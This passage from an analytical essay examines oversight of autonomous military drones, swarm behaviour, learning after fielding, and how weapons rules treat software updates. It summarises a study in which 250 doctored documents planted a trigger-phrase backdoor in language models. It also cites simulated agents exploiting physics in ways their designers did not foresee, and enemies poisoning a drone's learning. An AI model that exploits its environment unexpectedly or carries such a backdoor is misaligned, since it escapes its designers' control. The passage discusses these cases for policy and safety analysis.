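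A more reliable machine is also harder to supervise. If a recogniser is wrong about one target in a thousand and an operator reviews fifty a day, the operator will encounter one mistake about every three weeks. After 999 correct answers, few people will check the next one closely. Vasankari discusses this "reliability-oversight paradox" in autonomous systems and proposes that people should support the machine instead of only overseeing it. One inexpensive measure is to insert known mistakes, as airport security does with fake images of weapons, and count how many the operators catch.

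### Swarms

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, offered a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone / time it needs from the operator) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds between decisions and each decision takes 10 seconds, one operator can manage seven drones. But decisions in a battle don't arrive evenly. When 20 drones find a convoy at the same time and the operator has the same 10 seconds to object to each, that leaves half a second per drone.

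Serhiy Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, told Reuters that managing 10 to 20 drones is nearly impossible without automation, Kirichenko reports. Swarmer sells that automation, but his estimate fits the arithmetic. In the same article, an unnamed Ukrainian official describes long-range attacks by up to 20 drones, in which some distract air defences while others head for the target, with people overseeing the AI.

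Supervising the group as a whole is hard because a group can behave in ways that no single drone's policy shows. In 1995, the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that all moved at the same speed, each taking the average direction of its neighbours plus a small random error. Sparse particles wandered in small groups, but when the researchers increased only the density, all the particles moved in the same direction. A test with five drones may therefore reveal little about how fifty would behave.

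Trained teams can also surprise the people who trained them. In 2019, OpenAI used self-play to train simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Then the seekers discovered they could ride across the arena on top of a box, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

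A swarm can cause harm without clever tactics. Suppose twenty drones run the same policy, which attacks the vehicle with the highest score. In tests with one drone, it hits one truck and the risk to people nearby is acceptable. In a swarm, all twenty detect the same convoy and choose the same truck. The first destroys it, and the other nineteen explode in the same street for no military gain. Developers can fix this fault by making the drones divide targets among themselves, but that requires radio links between the drones, which an enemy can also jam.

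Run-time assurance helps with some of this. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, a rule that works well as a barrier function. Twenty drones have 190 such pairs and fifty have 1,225. The run-time assurance filter can still keep every pair apart, but the drones may block one another. The spacing rule also doesn't limit how many drones attack the same street.

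### Limits that don't need a link

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a commander's control doesn't end when radio contact is lost. The commander can set the area, time and type of target before launch, and those limits still apply under jamming. Under a similar rule in the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost contact could attack only targets an operator had already selected.

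This reply is strong, but more so for some limits than for others. A time limit is the most reliable, since a drone needs only a clock to follow it. It is also the best substitute for the missing operator, because the commander's knowledge of the area becomes more out of date with every minute. If a civilian vehicle enters an empty area about once an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 28% during a 20-minute mission and 8% during a 5-minute mission.

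An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the operator's link will often jam satellite navigation too. Search's figure for the drift of a fighter's inertial system was at least 1.5 kilometres an hour, or 500 metres in 20 minutes. After 20 minutes, a drone with that drift would have to keep its estimated position at least 500 metres from every edge of a square two kilometres on each side to be sure of staying inside. That leaves a square one kilometre on each side, a quarter of the area. A cheap drone would drift faster unless it could recognise the ground with its camera.

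The limit on target type is the weakest, because the drone's own recogniser enforces it. A Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Lexus asked Kirichenko what would happen if Russian soldiers began dressing as civilians to avoid being targeted. An operator might notice how they move or what they carry, but a drone out of contact has only its training and the limits set before launch. The commander therefore has to choose a place and time where a mistake about the target would do little harm.

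## Whether a weapon should go on learning after it is fielded

The limits a commander sets before launch work only if the drone behaves like the one the developers tested, and learning after fielding can change its behavior. But a policy that never changes gets worse as the enemy repaints its trucks, changes its tactics and moves to new ground. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists drift after fielding among the problems that rules for older automatic weapons don't address.

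"Continued learning" covers three practices with very different risks. A drone can change its own parameters during a mission. Developers can retrain it between missions and test the new version before releasing it. Or the drone can adjust a few settings in flight, within limits engineers set and tested beforehand.

### What each practice offers

The best argument for learning during a mission is that a drone that loses part of a propeller over enemy territory can't wait for its developers to update it. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), Jiahe Pan and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed how fast a drone can adapt. Their system starts with a simple model of how a quadcopter moves, compares its predictions with the real flight, and learns a correction. It then trains the policy in a simulator that includes the correction. The simulator can calculate directly how a small change in each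 parameter would alter the flight, so training needs far less trial and error than PPO.

The policy adapted to unfamiliar disturbances, such as wind or extra weight, within five seconds of training. Its hovering error was up to 81% smaller than that of an established adaptive controller and up to 55% smaller than that of another learned controller.

This is strong evidence about flying, but we can infer little from it about choosing targets. A hovering drone gets accurate feedback many times a second by measuring how far it has drifted, whereas a drone that hits an ambulance gets no comparable signal that it made a mistake.

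Retraining between missions is slower, but developers can combine recordings from many drones, label them, and discard a new version that does worse than the old one. Air forces have updated the threat libraries in their radar warning receivers this way for decades. Zvook's microphone network in Ukraine does something similar when a new missile appears. However, every drone remains vulnerable until the update arrives.

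Bounded adjustment gives up some flexibility to make testing easier. In 2022, Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data to help a drone cope with wind. In flight, the network stayed fixed, and only the numbers that combined its outputs changed. With three outputs, the arrangement looks like this:

correction = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + a₃φ₃(x)

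Here x describes the drone's motion, the φ's are the fixed network's outputs, and the a's change in flight. Suppose each φ is always between −1 and 1, and engineers restrict each a to between −2 and 2 newtons. The correction can then never exceed 6 newtons, regardless of the weather or anything an enemy does to the sensors. Testers also have only three numbers to explore instead of thousands. They can fly the drone at all eight combinations of extreme settings, though that doesn't prove every setting in between is safe. However, a badly damaged drone that needs a correction of 8 newtons will probably crash.

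A drone can also adapt without changing any parameters. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Jonas Eschmann, Dario Albani and Giuseppe Loianno used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadcopter, and then trained one small policy to imitate them all. This policy has only 2,084 parameters, yet it flew ten real quadcopters weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Its memory of recent steps lets it adjust to an unfamiliar aircraft within milliseconds.

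RAPTOR weakens the case for learning during a mission because it provides much of the same benefit with a frozen policy. But testers have to try the policy with different recent histories, since the same observation can lead to different commands.

### How an update erases earlier skills

A neural network stores new skills in the same parameters as its old ones, so training on new data can make it worse at tasks it already does well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

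A toy policy with two parameters shows how it happens. In a strong crosswind, the drone leans into the wind at this angle:

lean in degrees = w₁ + w₂ × p

Here p is 1 if the drone is carrying a bulky package and 0 if it isn't. Both parameters start at 5, so the drone correctly leans 10 degrees with the package. Then the army stops using packages for a month. Without one, the drone leans 5 degrees when it should lean 8, and training on the month's flights raises w₁ to 8. Those flights contain no information about w₂, so it stays at 5. When the packages return, the drone leans 13 degrees, 3 more than it should.

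Values of 8 and 2 would have suited both kinds of flight. Training would reach those values if developers mixed data from old flights with data from the new ones, a method called replay. Replay is easy at a base with an archive, but harder on a cheap drone with little storage.

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method that doesn't need the old data. It penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

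minimise loss on new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the earlier tasks depended on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy example, if the penalty had the same weight as the error on new flights, w₁ would stop halfway, at 6.5. The method limits forgetting, but here it also limits learning, so the drone would lean 1.5 degrees too little without the package and 1.5 degrees too much with it.

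Careful developers can cause a similar loss. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a system for one setting can make it worse in places where it was originally trained but never field-tested. In their example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in the tropics or East Asia. They base this on how AI models generally behave, not on a trial with a weapon. Their warning still suggests that rerunning the old tests from every landscape after each update would be an easy precaution.

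### Two hundred drones, two hundred policies

If 200 drones learn separately during their missions, the army will soon have 200 different policies. Showing that each one fails on fewer than 1% of flights would require 300 failure-free flights per drone, or 60,000 in total, and the policies would have to stay fixed during testing.

One advantage of separate learning is that drones that have learned different things may fail at different times, whereas identical frozen copies all fail together. But the army wouldn't know which drone had which flaw, and it could get much of the same protection by fielding three or four tested versions.

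Drift is worse for swarms, because each drone's policy was trained to work with other drones that behaved in a particular way. Drift also makes accidents harder to investigate. If a drone attacks a bus, investigators need the parameters it had at that moment, but an attack drone usually destroys them along with itself.

Tests of the old version still provide some information about the new one, within limits. If testers run both versions under the same conditions, then:

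new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of flights in which the two versions act differently

If 3,000 flights without a failure put the old version's failure rate below about 0.1%, and the new version acts differently in 2% of flights, then the new version's failure rate is below about 2.1%. Testers can concentrate on the flights where the two versions differ. This method works reasonably well for decisions to strike or hold fire, which a small update may leave mostly unchanged. It is nearly useless for motor commands, because retraining slightly changes almost all of them. It also applies only to the conditions in which testers compared the two versions.

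### When the enemy supplies the lessons

Before a system is fielded, its developers choose what it learns from. If it goes on learning during a war, much of its new data comes from watching the enemy. The enemy can stage what the system observes, which is a form of data poisoning that doesn't require breaking into a computer.

Suppose a reusable drone drops small charges and scores each attack from its own video, with 1 for a large fire and 0 for anything else. It keeps an estimate of how well attacks on each kind of object work, and updates it after every attack:

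new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (score − old estimate)

Attacks on real trucks cause a large fire 60% of the time, so the drone's estimate for trucks is 0.6. Its estimate for decoys starts at 0.2, but the enemy fills the decoys with fuel so that they always burn. Four attacks on decoys, made when no truck is in sight, raise that estimate to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and then 0.67, so the drone will now choose a decoy over a truck. The update rule worked correctly throughout, but the enemy controlled the scores it used.

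A large archive doesn't necessarily dilute bad data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding 250 doctored documents to the training text taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The same number worked for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the doctored documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

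The researchers deliberately chose a harmless effect and knew exactly how their documents would enter training. An enemy staging scenes for passing drones would have much less control. But the result undermines the assumption that a few hundred bad examples can't matter among millions of good ones.

An enemy may also want a weapon to attack the wrong people. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents, after which the United States might lose access to foreign bases and airspace. His letter concerns autonomous weapons in general, but a weapon that learns during a mission would give an adversary another way to manipulate it.

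Retraining at base makes poisoning harder, because people can inspect the data first. They can limit how much data comes from any one place and test each new version of the model on pictures the enemy could not have staged. These checks won't catch everything, since a good decoy can also fool the person labelling the picture.

### The Pentagon's retesting rule

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that "any further changes" to a weapon after its initial operational tests go through appropriate checks to ensure that critical safety features still work. The directive never uses the words "machine learning", but the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change.

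The rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers a learned policy that only flies the weapon to a target an operator has picked. Testers should use automated tools and simulation where they can. A bigger change may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data, partly so that they can correct bad behaviour after fielding. Retraining between missions fits this requirement well. Unrestricted learning during a mission is much harder to reconcile with the directive, because the weapon would use each new version before anyone could test it. Bounded adjustment could comply if the original tests covered the full range of settings.

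Most weapons that select their own targets also need a new review by three senior officials if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the retesting rule.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office lost about half its staff in 2025, will partly determine how strict the retesting is. The rule may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive. The same memorandum requires safeguards so that no company or adversary can "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement seems aimed mainly at suppliers and hackers,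 but an enemy who retrains a weapon with decoys would arguably be modifying it too.

### China, the Red Cross and the UN draft

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics. Such weapons are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve. China defines evolving as learning from their surroundings and expanding their abilities beyond human expectations.

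This probably excludes very little, although it sounds like a ban on continued learning. The paper appears to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so a weapon that learned new tactics every hour would be acceptable if it had a working off switch. A developer could also easily avoid the test of human expectations by writing "may discover new tactics" in the specification and then claiming to have expected them.

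Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise definitions like China's because they leave out most weapons that armies already have or will have soon. They would require closer oversight whenever a weapon needs AI to work and that AI both brings risks such as drift and helps decide or advise on the use of force. Unlike China's definition, this test would cover a recogniser that doesn't learn after it is fielded and gets worse as the war changes.

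The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover a weapon whose way of selecting targets changes during use. Retraining a weapon at base is less of a problem, provided people can still predict what each new version will do.

The UN expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) came closest to a rule about learning itself. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would require states to ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready by August to negotiate based on the group's text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version from June 2026 and a final report, so the wording may have changed.

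Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks, records objections to the word "significantly". Some participants also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted new training and technical support after each modification.

The phrase "mission parameters" may be an even bigger problem. Suppose a drone has orders to attack army trucks inside a set area for twenty minutes. During the mission, its recognition software learns from a few bad examples and starts classifying buses as army trucks. The drone now attacks buses, but a government could argue that the mission parameters haven't changed because the orders, area and time limit are the same. A better rule would also cover changes to how the weapon recognises its targets.

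### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews of modifications.

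The article doesn't define "new". Under the strictest reading, every change of parameters would make a system a new weapon, so a drone that learns in flight would become a new weapon many times a minute. No legal office could review every change, and most of the changes would make no legal difference.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews is more practical. It covers existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, as well as weapons modified after passing an earlier review. This works well for a bigger warhead, but learning can change what a weapon hits without changing its stated function, as in the bus example.

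Hua's standard of reasonably predictable compliance with the law suggests a third test, which would require a new review whenever an update weakens the grounds for expecting the weapon to comply. This is the best of the three tests in principle, because it directly concerns what the law is meant to protect. But no one can tell whether an update needs a new review without first testing it, so this standard can't justify releasing an untested update.

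### A new version every Friday

Suppose an army has drones that pick out army trucks without human help, and its developers release new software every Friday. The table compares four changes they might face.

| Change | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 UN draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the recogniser on pictures of army trucks under new nets | New tests, probably no new senior review | Allows it, since people make the change |
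| Developers add pickup trucks carrying soldiers as targets | New tests and probably a new senior review | Allows the change, though other limits apply |
| The army moves the same software from farmland to a town | Possibly new tests, and a senior review if the earlier approval covered only farmland | Has no rule on learning that applies |
| A drone changes how it recognises trucks during a mission | New tests, which nobody can run in time | Unclear, because its stated mission is the same |

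Counting software changes isn't enough. When the drone moves to a town, its code stays the same, but there are far more civilians it could mistake for targets.

The new nets are a typical case, and a week is enough for a useful check. Ten drones can make 300 twenty-minute flights in about ten hours, and if none fails, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about four months, and by then weekly updates would have produced about seventeen newer versions. Weekly updates therefore make sense only if the army can accept the weaker evidence, for example because it uses the drones where there are few civilians. Even then, the tests should include ambulances and buses, because training on trucks under nets could make the recogniser worse at telling them from trucks.

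Small updates can still do a lot of damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was a routine change to the data its program used to detect attacks, and the company hadn't tried it on a small group of customers first. An army could send each new version to a few drones, wait a day before sending it to the rest, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

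Small changes also add up. If each weekly update alters 1% of the drone's strike decisions, a year of updates could alter as many as 52%, even though no single update looked substantial. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a full review, as well as with the previous week's.

Armies could adapt a method that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices. The agency can approve a manufacturer's plan for the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new application. For the truck drones, military lawyers could approve a list of targets and environments, a set of tests that every version must pass, and a maximum amount of change since the last full review. Developers could then release an update for the nets on Friday, but they would need a new review before adding pickup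 trucks or sending the drones into a town.

This is the most workable answer for a wartime army, but it depends on the army finding out about mistakes. An army may never learn that its drone hit a family's van, whereas doctors and patients can report a faulty medical device. Commanders will also want to widen the plan whenever the war goes badly. The plan can't cover a drone that changes how it identifies trucks during flight, because nobody can compare the new version with the approved one before the drone strikes.
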